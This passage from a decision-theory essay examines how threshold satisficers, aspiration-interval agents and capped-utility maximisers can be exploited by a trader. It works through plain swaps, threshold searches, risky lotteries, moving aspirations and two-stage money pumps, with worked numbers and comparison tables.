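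Second goals are part of the design that Dima and colleagues propose. Because many actions satisfy their agent's main goal, they want to use the remaining freedom for other criteria, such as a low variance of the total, few side effects, or behaviour close to that of a trusted default policy. They advise against having the agent strictly optimise these criteria, since optimisation can have unintended consequences. Instead, each action a gets a loss g(a) that combines the criteria, and the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

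exp(−β × g(a)),

where β determines how strongly the loss affects the choice.

A tiny advantage then no longer guarantees that the agent will give up its surplus. If the swap and the current holding have almost the same loss, the agent accepts with a probability just over one half, so the trader again needs about two offers. If the default policy is to keep the current holding, the swap has the higher loss. When β times the difference is 3, the agent accepts with a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or slightly less than 5%, and a trader who can repeat the offer needs about 21 attempts on average to get the surplus. Softening the second goal therefore slows the trader down, but the trader still gets the surplus eventually unless something limits the number of offers.

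### How a trader finds the threshold

So far the trader has known that the threshold is 100. A trader that does not know this can find out by making offers. Suppose it only knows that the agent holds 150, accepts every tie, and has a threshold somewhere between 0 and 150. It offers the midpoint of the range. If the agent accepts less than it has, the offer must be at or above the threshold, and if the agent refuses, the offer must be below it. Either way the trader has halved the range. After eight offers the range has a width of 150/2⁸, or about 0.59:

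| Offer | Agent's reply | Threshold lies between | Agent now holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | refuses | 75 and 150 | 150 |
| 112.50 | accepts | 75 and 112.50 | 112.50 |
| 93.75 | refuses | 93.75 and 112.50 | 112.50 |
| 103.13 | accepts | 93.75 and 103.13 | 103.13 |
| 98.44 | refuses | 98.44 and 103.13 | 103.13 |
| 100.78 | accepts | 98.44 and 100.78 | 100.78 |
| 99.61 | refuses | 99.61 and 100.78 | 100.78 |
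| 100.20 | accepts | 99.61 and 100.20 | 100.20 |

The trader takes the surplus while it searches for the threshold. Every acceptance moves the agent closer to 100, and by the eighth offer the trader has 49.80 of the surplus of 50. The trader loses nothing when the agent refuses, even if the agent refuses all eight offers, as it would have if its threshold had been above 150.

If the agent settles ties by tossing a coin, an acceptance still shows that the offer meets its threshold, but a refusal may only reflect the toss. The trader can therefore repeat each offer up to seven times before concluding that it is too low. An offer that meets the threshold will be refused seven times in a row in only one of 128 cases, so the risk of error is small, and the whole search takes at most 56 offers. An agent that always keeps its holding refuses every offer, so the trader learns nothing about its threshold.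 If the agent settles ties by choosing whatever takes less effort, the trader can make accepting each offer slightly easier than refusing it, and the agent will then answer as if it accepted every tie.

The agent could try to mislead the trader by refusing offers that pass, but it has no motive to do so while its holding is at least 100, and the search never takes it lower.

The trader's ignorance of the threshold does protect the agent when the trader can make only one offer. If the trader regards every threshold between 0 and 150 as equally likely, an offer of y gains it 150 − y with probability y/150. Its best offer is y = 75, which has an expected gain of 37.50. An agent whose threshold is 100 refuses that offer and keeps everything.

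### Income

The limit applies only to the surplus the agent already has, and the agent may acquire more. Suppose it earns 50 a month and a trader visits after every payment. The trader takes 50 at the start and another 50 in each of the next twelve months, for a total of 650, while the agent always has at least 100. The total loss can never exceed the initial surplus plus the agent's later earnings, but that sum has no upper limit if the agent keeps earning.

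This applies only to income that the agent does not foresee or cannot sign away. If the agent expects the twelve payments and can sell its claim to them, they count toward the expected value of its holding, which is then 750. The trader can take the whole 650 at once by offering 100 for everything.

The loss also grows without limit if the threshold applies separately to each of many tasks. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* applies its threshold to each choice and measures failure by the agent's "satisficing regret", added up over all rounds. An agent that meets its threshold every time has zero satisficing regret. A trader could take 50 from it in each of a thousand rounds, 50,000 in total, and its regret would stay at zero.

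### Thresholds that move

The loss grows in another way if the threshold itself falls. Suppose that the agent regards 90% of its current holding as enough. With 150 its threshold is 135, and it may accept 135. Its threshold is then 121.50, and after the next swap 109.35. After n swaps it has

150 × 0.9ⁿ.

After four swaps the agent has 98.42, which is lower than it could have gone with a fixed threshold of 100. After ten it has 52.30, and after 48 it has less than 1. Each swap takes only what is surplus at the time, but the surpluses add up to nearly all of the original 150.

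Money-pump arguments do not cover this case, because each swap changes the agent's preferences, and *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that they stay the same throughout. The agent is satisfied when it accepts 121.50, but that amount was too little by the preferences it had at the start.

Foresight protects the agent if it judges the future by its present threshold. Suppose that the trader will make ten offers, each for 90% of whatever the agent then holds, and that the agent knows it will accept ties. It expects to end up far below 135 if it accepts the first offer, whereas refusing lets it face the same decision again with its 150 intact. It therefore refuses the first nine offers and accepts the tenth, losing 15, which was its whole surplus at the start. The agent slides towards 0 only if it does not see the later offers coming or does not care now about what it will have later.

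Economists have studied moving thresholds mostly under the name of adaptive aspiration levels. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, model players in a repeated game who change their action only if it paid less than they aspired to, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, uses a version of this model with an explicit rule for updating:

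new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the aspiration moves. With λ = 0.8, an agent that aspires to 100 and keeps receiving 150 will next aspire to 110, then 118, then 124.4.

This rule behaves quite differently from the 90% rule when a trader can only make offers. Adaptation then works in the agent's favour, because an agent that accepts nothing below its aspiration never gets a payoff that could lower it. If the trader takes the agent to 100 at once, its aspiration stays at 100. If the trader waits, the surplus shrinks from 50 to 40, then to 32, then to 25.60. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* lets the aspiration move towards the best average performance of any action so far, which would have a similar effect while that average stays near 150.

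In many games it cannot, because the other player partly determines what it gets. In Napel's game, one player proposes either an equal split of 2 each or an unequal split of 3 for itself and 1 for the other. The other player can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. Players stick to an action that satisfied them and otherwise may change it. Napel proves that, without random disturbances, the players always settle into a fixed pattern. One possible pattern is permanent disagreement, in which both players get 0 in every round and have come to aspire to 0, so neither has a reason to change.

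This outcome is fragile, because disagreement becomes rare if the players' aspirations occasionally shift at random. In Napel's main simulation, about 1.5% of rounds end in disagreement. How the players divide the money is less certain and depends partly on their characters. His simulations indicate that players do better if they are slow to lower their aspirations and slow to change their actions after a large disappointment. This suggests that a trader does better against an agent that lowers its threshold quickly.

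Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, ask whether an opponent can exploit such an agent. They call a learning algorithm secure if, with high probability, its long-run average payoff comes close to the most it could guarantee itself with a single action, whatever the other players do. Their basic satisficing algorithm uses the same updating rule as Napel's. It repeats an action that met its aspiration and otherwise picks one at random. They show that this algorithm is not secure in all games.

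A small example illustrates how it can fail. Let the agent have ten actions. One always pays 2, and the other nine pay either 0 or 1, as the opponent decides. The agent starts with an aspiration of 2, λ is 0.8, and the first action is random:

1. In the first four rounds, the opponent makes the nine bad actions pay 0. If the agent picks a bad action every time, its aspiration falls to 1.60, 1.28, 1.02 and finally 0.82.
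2. From the fifth round on, the opponent makes the bad actions pay 1. If the agent picks a bad action once more, it gets 1, which is now more than it aspires to, so it repeats that action forever.

This happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The agent is then satisfied with 1 per round, although it could have had 2. If it finds the good action along the way, it stays with that action and the opponent fails.

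Crandall and Goodrich fix the algorithm by occasionally moving the aspiration to levels the agent has learned to associate with high payoffs. They prove that this version is secure in all games of the kind they consider. A similar change might help a trading agent whose threshold follows its holding. If the agent sometimes reset its threshold to 90% of the most it had ever held, it would refuse the next bad offer, but it would not recover what it had already given away.

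Some evidence suggests that people behave in this adaptive way. *Satisficing and fairness in ultimatum bargaining game experiments* (2002) fits a model with adapting aspirations to earlier experiments on dividing money, and finds that between 77.7% and 96.7% of the observed behaviour is consistent with it. This does not prove that the subjects' thresholds moved, since other models may fit as well, and the model does not explain the subjects' starting aspirations.

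### Agents that aim at a range

Dima and colleagues' agent has an aspiration set rather than a threshold. In the simplest case the set is an interval, and the agent has to act so that the expected total of some quantity falls inside it. It plans with a model of its environment that gives the probability of every result of every action. At each step it works out which expected totals are still possible, then assigns a new interval to each action and each situation that may follow, so that the average of these intervals stays within the original one.

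A threshold satisficer is roughly the special case in which the upper end of the interval is the highest value the agent can reach. If the interval runs from 100 to 150 and the agent holds 150, it finds everything from 100 upwards acceptable, so a trader can take up to 50. In general, an agent whose holding lies inside the interval can lose at most the difference between that holding and the lower end.

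The interval also moves during the task, but it cannot slide towards 0 as it can under the 90% rule. The later intervals must average out to something within the first, so the agent cannot gradually become satisfied with less. This guarantee depends on the model being correct, so it does not cover what happens after a trader the model left out makes an offer.

Even with a correct model, the agent may accept offers that a threshold satisficer would refuse. The algorithm selects one action by any criteria the designer likes and makes it as probable as the interval permits. It then balances that action with another that moves the expected value in the opposite direction. Suppose the selected action is to trade its 150 for 80. Accepting for certain would give an expected value of 80, which is too low. If the agent accepts with probability 5/7 and otherwise keeps its 150, the expected value is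 100, which is just enough. The trader's expected gain is still 50, but the agent ends up with 80 five times out of seven.

An upper limit below the agent's holding can force it to accept a losing trade with some probability. Suppose the agent aims for an expected value between 100 and 120, holds 150, and can only keep it or accept the trader's offer of 100. Keeping the 150 for certain would overshoot the interval, so the agent has to accept with a probability of at least 3/5. The trader then gains at least 30 on average, and no tie-breaking rule can prevent this. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out as a satisficer can later have an upper limit below what it could reach, because the algorithm may shrink the interval as the task goes on. They regard this as an advantage because the agent then avoids maximising in more situations, but it could also let a trader take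 the excess.

Shrinking the interval also reduces what a trader can take from an agent whose prospects lie inside it. One schedule the paper suggests narrows the interval in equal steps to a single point. With five steps to go, a width of 50 falls to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The extreme case is the agent in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, whose expected value must equal a given target from the start. Once its prospects match a target of 100, it accepts no swap for anything lower, so there is no surplus for a trader to take. But if it holds 150, it has to get rid of exactly 50, and the trader's swap lets it do that.

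It may not matter if an agent loses some of the quantity it aims for. Dima and colleagues do not assume that more of it is better, and someone who asks for a cup of tea may have no use for five. The surplus can then be in what the agent spends to reach its goal. One of their examples is a buyer who wants ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. If the seller would accept 40 cents each, the total price could be anything from 4 to 10 euros, and the buyer would be satisfied at 10. A designer could lower the buyer's limit to 50 cents each, which would leave the seller at most 1 euro of extra profit. But the buyer would then have fewer acceptable ways to get the fruit, and the design is supposed to give it the freedom to choose a safe one.

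## Swaps that trade safety for risk

Plain swaps leave the agent with an expected value of at least 100, but the agent can still end up with much less money. Suppose a trader offers it a 1% chance of 10,000 in exchange for its sure 150. The gamble has an expected value of 100, so a threshold satisficer is indifferent and may accept, which would leave it with nothing 99% of the time.

The trader can bring the probability of ending with nothing as close to 1 as it likes by offering a large enough prize. A chance p of winning 100/p always has an expected value of 100, so the agent might also accept a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million. The only limit is the largest prize the trader can credibly promise. If that is 1,000, the agent keeps at least a 10% chance of winning something.

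Most of this risk comes from judging a lottery by its average result and ignoring how widely the results are spread. An agent that maximises expected value does this too, so it is indifferent between 150 for sure and a 1.5% chance of 10,000, which would leave it with nothing 98.5% of the time. The threshold only makes an agent willing to accept a 1% chance instead of 1.5%, and that difference is worth 50 on average to the trader. An agent that must hit an expected total exactly, like the one in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, also ignores the spread, so a sure 100 and a 1% chance of 10,000 both meet a target of 100.

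The trader can also leave the agent's money alone and add a small risk of a large loss. The expected loss can't exceed the surplus of 50, so a loss with probability q can be as large as 50/q, which is 500 when q is 10% and 5,000 when q is 1%. The agent might therefore insure someone against a 1% risk of losing 5,000 without charging a premium, although a fair premium would be 50. It would then have a 99% chance of keeping its 150 and a 1% chance of ending up 4,850 in debt.

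### A loss in one state and no gain in the other

Suppose the agent holds a contract that pays 300 if a fair coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, written (300, 100). The trader offers to swap it for (300, 0). The new contract pays the same on heads but 0 instead of 100 on tails, and the agent strictly prefers 100 to 0. But the expected value only falls from 200 to 150, so both contracts score 100 and the agent is indifferent between them.

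This violates what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Strong Principle of Eventwise Dominance. The principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gamble's result is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in some event with positive probability. The agent should therefore prefer (300, 100), but it does not.

Swapping 150 for a 1% chance of 10,000 also violates dominance, if we go by the agent's own ranking of sums. The agent will get either 10,000, which it likes exactly as much as 150, or 0, which it likes less. Someone who always prefers more money would count the 10,000 as a gain, so for them this swap does not violate dominance. Swapping (300, 100) for (300, 0) is a clearer case because it offers no gain on either ranking.

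In some cases the agent even prefers the option that the principle rules out. Suppose the agent holds (100, 50), with an expected value of 75, and is offered (300, 0), with an expected value of 150. By its own ranking, the new contract is no better on heads and worse on tails. But the new contract scores 100 and the old one scores 75, so the agent strictly prefers the new one, and no tie-breaking rule can prevent the swap. The agent would pay any fee below 75 to make it.

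All these violations require a prize above the threshold. If neither lottery can pay more than 100, neither expected value can exceed 100, so the agent ranks the lotteries as a maximiser would. A larger prize can cause a violation because the agent ignores the excess over 100 when it compares sure sums but counts it when it calculates an average. The agent would not care about 9,900 of the 10,000 if it had the money for sure, yet that 9,900 contributes 99 of the gamble's expected value of 100.

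A defender of the agent could reject the dominance principle along with Independence, just as they could reject the principle about sourings. But many who give up Independence want to keep some form of dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of the agent's ranking, and a higher chance of reaching some level. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) adopts the axiom that an agent must prefer the dominating lottery, and notes that Independence implies this axiom but is stronger. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general principle of choice, partly because maximising expected utility seems implausible when a tiny probability of an extreme payoff determines the choice.

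Even this less demanding theory rules out the threshold satisficer's indifference. A sure 150 gives the agent something it likes as much as 100, while the gamble has only a 1% chance of doing so.

The defender might answer that the agent cares only about averages, and that it ranks sure sums as it does because the average of a sure sum is the sum itself. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the agent is worse off on tails. This is consistent, but it makes the agent a poor model of someone who only wants enough, because a person who needs 100 needs it on tails too.

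### A loss in every state

The threshold satisficer always refuses a lottery whose outcome it ranks below that of its current holding in every state. Such a lottery, like the worse gamble in the pump for Allais preferences, pays less than 100 in every state, so its expected value is below both 100 and the expected value of the holding.

The two-class satisficer also refuses such a lottery. Suppose it holds X, which yields x(s) in state s, and a trader offers Y, which yields y(s). If the agent ranks Y below X in every state, then X meets the threshold and Y falls short in every state, so x(s) ≥ 100 > y(s). The expected values then satisfy EV(X) ≥ 100 > EV(Y), so X as a whole meets the threshold and Y does not.

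"Every state" cannot be replaced with "almost every state". The agent that swaps 150 for a 1% chance of 10,000 does worse in 99 cases out of 100, but the swap is still acceptable because the agent does no worse in the remaining case.

The two-class satisficer also violates the stronger principle when it swaps (300, 100) for (300, 0). The 100 on tails passes and the 0 fails, but both contracts pass as a whole because their expected values are above 100. Unlike the threshold satisficer, it can also violate the principle when there is no large prize. If it holds an even chance of 100 or 0, the expected value of 50 fails, and so does a sure 0, so it may give away a one in two chance of a passing result for nothing. The result about every state also protects it less, since a drop from 80 to 0 is not a loss by its ranking.

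Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, use the weaker principle, which they call statewise dominance, in a study of how a society should rank risky policies. They note that it follows from expected utility theory. The reverse does not hold, because the threshold satisficer satisfies statewise dominance but violates expected utility theory.

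### Capping before averaging

The capped-utility maximiser may also swap 150 for 100, so that swap alone does not show that an agent violates expected utility theory. But it refuses both risky swaps. It values 150 for sure at 100 and a 1% chance of 10,000 at only 1, because it counts the prize as 100. It values (300, 100) at 100 and (300, 0) at 50. It can never violate eventwise dominance by its own ranking, because it values a lottery at the average of its values for the results, and that average falls if one of these values falls and none rises.

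The difference between the two agents is easiest to see in terms of shortfalls. The threshold satisficer tries to minimise the shortfall of the expected value,

max(0, 100 − EV),

while the capped-utility maximiser tries to minimise the expected shortfall, that is, the average over all results x of

max(0, 100 − x).

For the 1% chance of 10,000, the shortfall of the expected value is 0, but the expected shortfall is 99. For (300, 0), the shortfall of the expected value is also 0, but the expected shortfall is 50.

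Adler and colleagues draw the same distinction for sufficientarianism, the view that morality is mainly about everyone having enough. They point out that if we only ask whether a person's expected utility is sufficient, it does not matter how far the person might fall below the threshold, as long as the probability is very small. They therefore look at each person's utility in each state. One ranking they study, upper-limit sufficientarianism, ignores utility above the threshold and minimises the expected sum of people's shortfalls, which may first be rescaled. For a single person and without rescaling, this is the capped-utility maximiser's ranking.

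Adler and colleagues show that upper-limit sufficientarianism satisfies both expected utility and continuity but gives up part of the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A society that uses this ranking does not care whether people who have enough get more.

### The surplus as a reserve

A capped-utility maximiser that is certain to keep its money has no use for anything above 100. But suppose it has 150 and there is a 10% chance that an accident will cost it 60. It will then have 150 with a probability of 90% and 90 with a probability of 10%. The expected value is 144, and the capped value is

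0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99.

The trader now asks for 44 in return for nothing, which would leave the agent with 106 and the same risk of an accident:

| | No accident (90%) | Accident (10%) | Expected value | Capped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 150 | 90 | 144 | 99 |
| After the swap | 106 | 46 | 100 | 94.6 |

The threshold satisficer may agree, since its expected value is still 100. The capped-utility maximiser refuses, because its value would fall from 99 to 94.6. If the threshold satisficer agrees, an accident would leave it 54 short of the threshold, compared with 10 short for either agent before the swap. It would have given away the surplus that protected it against the accident, because it still had enough on average.

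To the capped-utility maximiser, a small extra sum is worth its amount times the probability that the agent will end up below 100. Here that probability is 10%, so the agent would not give up even 1 for nothing, whatever its tie-breaking rule. It would like to have 160, so that even an accident would leave it with 100. Above 160 it is indifferent again, so a trader may get 40 from it if it has 200.

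If there is no upper limit to what the agent might lose, it always wants more money, although an extra unit may be worth almost nothing to it. Tarsney describes a similar effect for stochastic dominance, which leaves many choices open on its own. But if the agent is uncertain in the right way about how much value the world contains independently of its choice, stochastic dominance captures most of the plausible implications of maximising expected value. In both cases, background uncertainty gives the agent a reason to care about differences it could otherwise ignore.

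The trader can also use the same uncertainty to get the surplus by taking over the risk. Suppose it offers the capped-utility maximiser a certain 100 in exchange for the agent's 150 and the risk of an accident. The agent strictly prefers the trade, because it raises its expected utility from 99 to 100. The trader pays 100 for something worth 144 on average, so its average gain is 44, as much as it gets from the threshold satisficer.

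The agent would make this swap even if the risk were much smaller. If the probability of an accident were one in a million, the capped value would be 99.99999, and the agent would still accept 100 for sure, giving up almost 50 to avoid an expected loss of 0.00006. So the capped-utility maximiser doesn't give up its reserve for nothing while it might need it, but it can give up far too much for the safety it wants.

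### Can a tie-breaking rule keep the agent safe?

A designer could tell the threshold satisficer to refuse any swap that it is otherwise indifferent to but that violates eventwise dominance by its own ranking. This works well if the agent starts with 150 for sure. It then refuses any lottery that might pay less than 100, because the lottery is worse in some state and better in none. The trader can still take the surplus by offering 100 for sure, but after any series of plain swaps the agent will have at least 100 whatever happens.

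The rule fails if the agent already faces a risk. Take the agent that has 150 without an accident and 90 with one. The rule stops it from going directly to 106 and 46, but the trader can get it there in two steps:

1. The trader offers 99 if there is no accident and 200 if there is. This is worse in one state and better in the other, so the rule allows it. The expected value is 109.10.
2. The trader then offers 106 and 46. This is better without an accident and worse with one, so the rule allows this too. The expected value is now 100.

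The agent could also break ties by choosing the option with the lower variance, one of the secondary criteria that Dima and colleagues suggest. An agent that always does this keeps a sure 150 when the trader offers a gamble. But if it holds an even chance of 160 or 140, it will insist on swapping that gamble for a sure 100, because the 100 has no variance.

The designer could instead have the capped-utility maximiser break ties in favour of the higher expected value. This agent would then refuse to swap 150 for 100. The same rule turns a threshold satisficer into an ordinary maximiser, but the capped agent still prefers 100 for sure to an even chance of 300 or 0. However, its preferences violate Continuity. It prefers 150 to 100 and 100 to 0, but it also prefers 100 to every mixture of 150 and 0, since any chance of 0 brings the expected capped value below 100. In a related result about societies,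 Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can give absolute priority to people below the threshold, count every riskless gain above it as an improvement, and also satisfy expected utility.

Gustafsson objects to such preferences because this agent would pay a fixed sum, here anything up to 50, to remove even the smallest chance of losing everything. He describes the argument as almost a money pump, because the agent does get a little extra safety for its payment. A designer might accept these payments. But this agent, like a maximiser, always wants more, so it is hard to call it satisfied.

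The table compares the agents without any of these extra rules. "Either" means the agent is indifferent, so its tie-breaking rule decides. Pairs in brackets give the payments on heads and tails, and "risk" stands for the 10% chance of losing 60.

| Trade | Threshold satisficer | Two-class satisficer | Capped-utility maximiser | Maximiser of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for 100 | either | either | either | refuses |
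| 150 for a 1% chance of 10,000 | either | either | refuses | refuses |
| (300, 100) for (300, 0) | either | either | refuses | refuses |
| (100, 50) for (300, 0) | accepts | accepts | refuses | accepts |
| (100, 0) for 0 | refuses | either | refuses | refuses |
| 150 with the risk for 106 with the risk | either | either | refuses | refuses |
| 150 with the risk for 100 without it | either | either | accepts | refuses |

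## Chance events between trades and losses below the threshold

Whatever swaps the threshold satisficer accepts, its holding keeps an expected value of at least 100 as long as the trader makes every offer before any draw takes place. The trader can get around this limit by waiting for a draw and then making another offer. Suppose the agent starts with 150 for sure:

1. The trader offers a 1% chance of 10,000 for the 150. Both score 100, so the agent may accept.
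2. The draw takes place. In 99 cases out of 100 the agent wins nothing, and the trader walks away.
3. If the agent wins, the trader offers it 100 for the 10,000. Both score 100 again, so the agent may accept.

An agent that accepts both offers has exchanged 150 for a 1% chance of 100, which has an expected value of 1. It ends up with less money whether it wins or loses the draw. The trader gains 149 on average, compared with at most 50 from plain swaps, and never has to pay out the 10,000.

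| Plan | Loses the draw (99%) | Wins the draw (1%) | Expected value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the gamble | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Take the gamble, keep the prize | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Take the gamble, swap the prize | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The draw is essential here. A reader's comment on Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* describes a more familiar money pump against someone with inconsistent preferences among gambles. The trader sells them one gamble, exchanges it for another, buys that one back for less than the first sold for, and starts again, without either gamble ever being resolved. This would not work on the threshold satisficer. Before the draw, it would refuse to trade the gamble it holds for a 1% chance of 100, because its gamble scores 100 and the 1% chance scores 1.

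### How much the agent can lose

With a threshold of t, the trader can offer a chance p of winning t/p, which always has an expected value of t. If the agent wins and then swaps the prize for t, the two trades together leave it with an expected value of

p × t.

The trader can make p as small as it likes, as long as it can credibly promise the prize, so it can take almost the whole 150.

The trader can take even more if the agent can go into debt. Suppose the trader's gamble pays 109,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise leaves the agent owing 1,000. The expected value is 1,090 − 990 = 100, so the agent may give up its 150 for this gamble. If it would then swap a win of 109,000 for 100, the expected value of the two trades together is 1 − 990 = −989. With larger debts and larger prizes, the loss has no limit.

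A trader that can't promise large prizes can use small ones repeatedly. It first offers an even chance of 200 or 0 for the 150. If the agent wins, the trader offers it 100 for the 200, then another even chance of 200 or 0 for the 100, and so on. After n rounds the agent still has 100 with a probability of 1/2ⁿ and otherwise has nothing, so the expected value of going along with the whole series is

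100/2ⁿ.

After seven rounds the expected value of the agent's plan is about 0.78, and the trader has never promised more than 200. A maximiser that starts with 100 may also accept one fair gamble after another, but it keeps what it wins, so the expected value of its plan stays at 100.

Chance events also let the trader take value from an agent below the threshold, which a plain swap could not do. Suppose the agent has 80 and the trader offers to exchange it for a 1% chance of 9,000, which has an expected value of 90. If the agent considers only this offer, it strictly prefers the gamble. If it wins, it may then swap the 9,000 for 100. It would then have given up 80 for a 1% chance of 100, which has an expected value of 1.

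The trader still can't bring an agent that starts at or above its threshold below 100 in every possible case. As long as the agent's holding has an expected value of at least 100, at least one result of the next draw must leave it with a holding worth 100 or more on average, and the agent won't trade that holding for anything worth less than 100 on average. Following these results from draw to draw leads to a case in which the agent ends up with at least 100, though that case may be extremely unlikely.

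### A loss by the agent's own ranking

A threshold satisficer that swaps 150 for 100 likes the result exactly as much as what it had, but the two-stage pump leaves it with something it likes less than the 150 it could have kept for free. It ends up with a 1% chance of 100, which scores 1, while the 150 scores 100. The agent would have refused if the trader had offered this exchange at the start. The 1% chance of 100 is also a souring of the 150, because it is certain to leave the agent with less money.

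The loss comes from one of the agent's two violations of Independence. The agent is indifferent between a certain 10,000 and a certain 100, but it prefers a 1% chance of 10,000 to a 1% chance of 100. In effect, the trader sells the agent a large prize before the draw, when the agent cares about its size, and buys it back afterwards, when the agent no longer does.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, examines a similar conflict between choices before and after a chance event. In one of his cases, a chance event determines which of two choices a person with Allais preferences will face. The person takes the option they prefer in either case. Together, the options they take form a plan that they like less than the opposite plan, because each result of the first plan corresponds to an equally likely and better result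 of the second. Gustafsson assumes the Principle of Prospect Guidance, under which a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers the prospect of another available plan. A person with Allais preferences can't comply with this principle in this case.

The threshold satisficer violates this principle if it takes the gamble and then swaps the prize, but it could have complied. In any finite series of offers and draws, it can comply by doing what a maximiser of expected value would do. At every point the maximiser's plan has the highest expected value still available, so it also has the highest score. So the agent's preferences alone never force it to act against them.

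This makes the two-stage pump non-forcing, since both swaps are optional. The trader also risks having to hand over 10,000 for something worth 150, which happens if the agent accepts the gamble, wins and keeps its prize. The risk may be worth taking, though. If the agent tosses a coin over the second offer and the trader can make that offer only once, the trader hands over 0.01 × (½ × 10,000 + ½ × 100) = 50.50 on average. It therefore gains an average of 99.50 from an agent that accepted the gamble, about twice what it could get from plain swaps.

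### What foresight can prevent

The pump counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent knows about both offers in advance. A trader who keeps the second offer secret may well get the money. But as *Money-Pump Arguments* points out, even a rational agent can lose money to a trader with better information.

To protect itself, the agent must predict its own choices as well as know the offers. Gustafsson describes two kinds of agent that fail to do this. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one, so it sees only that the gamble and the 150 score the same. A naive agent considers the whole series and starts on a plan with an acceptable prospect, without asking whether it will follow through. It might take the gamble planning to keep the prize, then win and have no objection to swapping the prize for 100.

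An agent with foresight starts from the last offer and works backwards. It knows that it might accept 100 for the 10,000, since its preferences don't rule this out. Taking the gamble could therefore lead to a prospect that scores 100 or one that scores 1, while refusing it leads to a score of 100. Gustafsson's rule, dominance backward induction, forbids an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. The agent therefore refuses the gamble, and it refuses the first even chance of 200 for the same reason.

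Reasoning backward from the last offer protects any threshold satisficer that holds a sure sum of at least 100, whatever series of offers and draws the trader announces. If the agent has refused every earlier offer, it can refuse the last one too and score 100. Refusing the second-to-last offer therefore also leads to a score of 100, and the same holds for each offer back to the first. An agent that reasons this way never accepts an offer that it expects to lead to a lower score. The trader can again take only the surplus of 50, which the agent may still give away in a plain swap.

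The argument depends on the agent having a safe holding that it can keep. If the agent already holds a gamble, it cannot avoid the gamble's random outcome by refusing the trader's offers.

### A forcing version

Suppose that the agent holds the 1% chance of 10,000 from the beginning. Its holding has an expected value of 100, so there is no surplus to take. The trader announces two offers:

1. Before the draw, it asks for a fee of 1 in return for nothing. If the agent pays, the trader goes away.
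2. If the agent refuses and then wins, the trader offers it 100 for the 10,000.

Suppose also that the agent expects to settle the tie at the second offer by tossing a coin. If it refuses to pay, it has a 0.5% chance of ending up with 10,000 and a 0.5% chance of ending up with 100. This is worth

0.005 × 10,000 + 0.005 × 100 = 50.50.

If it pays, its gamble is worth 99. Both numbers are below the threshold, where the agent wants more, so it strictly prefers to pay. It then has 9,999 if it wins and a debt of 1 if it loses. This gamble is a souring of the one it could have kept by refusing both offers, and is worth 99 instead of 100.

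The trader can ask for a good deal more than 1. If the agent will accept the later swap with probability a, then refusing the fee is worth 100 − 99a, and the agent will pay any fee below

99 × a.

This is 49.50 if the agent settles ties with a coin toss and 99 if it accepts every tie. Even an agent that rarely accepts a tie may pay almost 99 if the trader can repeat the second offer as often as it likes, because the agent can predict that it will eventually accept.

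The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The agent knows both offers, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
- It prefers a higher expected value when it is below its threshold.
- After the draw, it considers only what it can still get. It does not matter to the agent then that the 10,000 was what made its gamble worth 100. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability.
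- It expects to accept the later swap with some positive probability, can't settle the matter in advance, and treats its own future choice like any other chance event.

Paying the fee ends the series, so the agent never reaches a point it could only have reached by choosing irrationally. The argument therefore does not need to assume that the agent would still trust its own reasoning after making a mistake. Gustafsson designs several of his own money pumps this way.

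The assumption about the coin is the easiest to reject. If the agent could decide now to keep the prize, refusing to pay the fee would be worth 100, and it would have no reason to pay. Gustafsson considers a similar reply on behalf of people with cyclic preferences, who pay at the start because they can't rely on themselves to refuse later offers. He answers that the structure of their preferences prevents them from refusing. The threshold satisficer's preferences don't prevent it from keeping the prize, so its defender can partly blame the coin. But the coin does harm only because the agent no longer sees a difference between 10,000 and 100 after winning.

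### Versions without a coin

If the agent's gamble has a surplus, the agent may have to pay out of caution alone. Suppose it has a 1% chance of winning 15,000, which has an expected value of 150. The trader asks for 50 and announces that, if the agent refuses and then wins, he will offer it 100 in exchange for the 15,000. Paying leaves an expected value of 100, which scores 100. Refusing scores 100 if the agent would keep the prize and 1 if it would swap the prize for the 100. Refusing might therefore turn out worse than paying but can't turn out better, so dominance backward induction requires the agent to pay.

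The agent then has to give up its whole surplus, whereas in a plain swap it could refuse. Caution can't take it below the threshold, because a fee of 51 would leave it with a score of 99, and refusing might then turn out better than paying.

A more damaging version works on an agent that breaks ties using a second goal, such as saving effort. Suppose the agent again holds a 1% chance of 10,000. Collecting the 10,000 would take an hour of paperwork, while collecting the trader's 100 would take 59 minutes. Before the draw, the agent strictly prefers a 1% chance of 10,000 to a 1% chance of 100, because the first scores 100 and the second scores 1. After winning, it strictly prefers the trader's 100, because both sums now score 100 and the smaller one takes less work.

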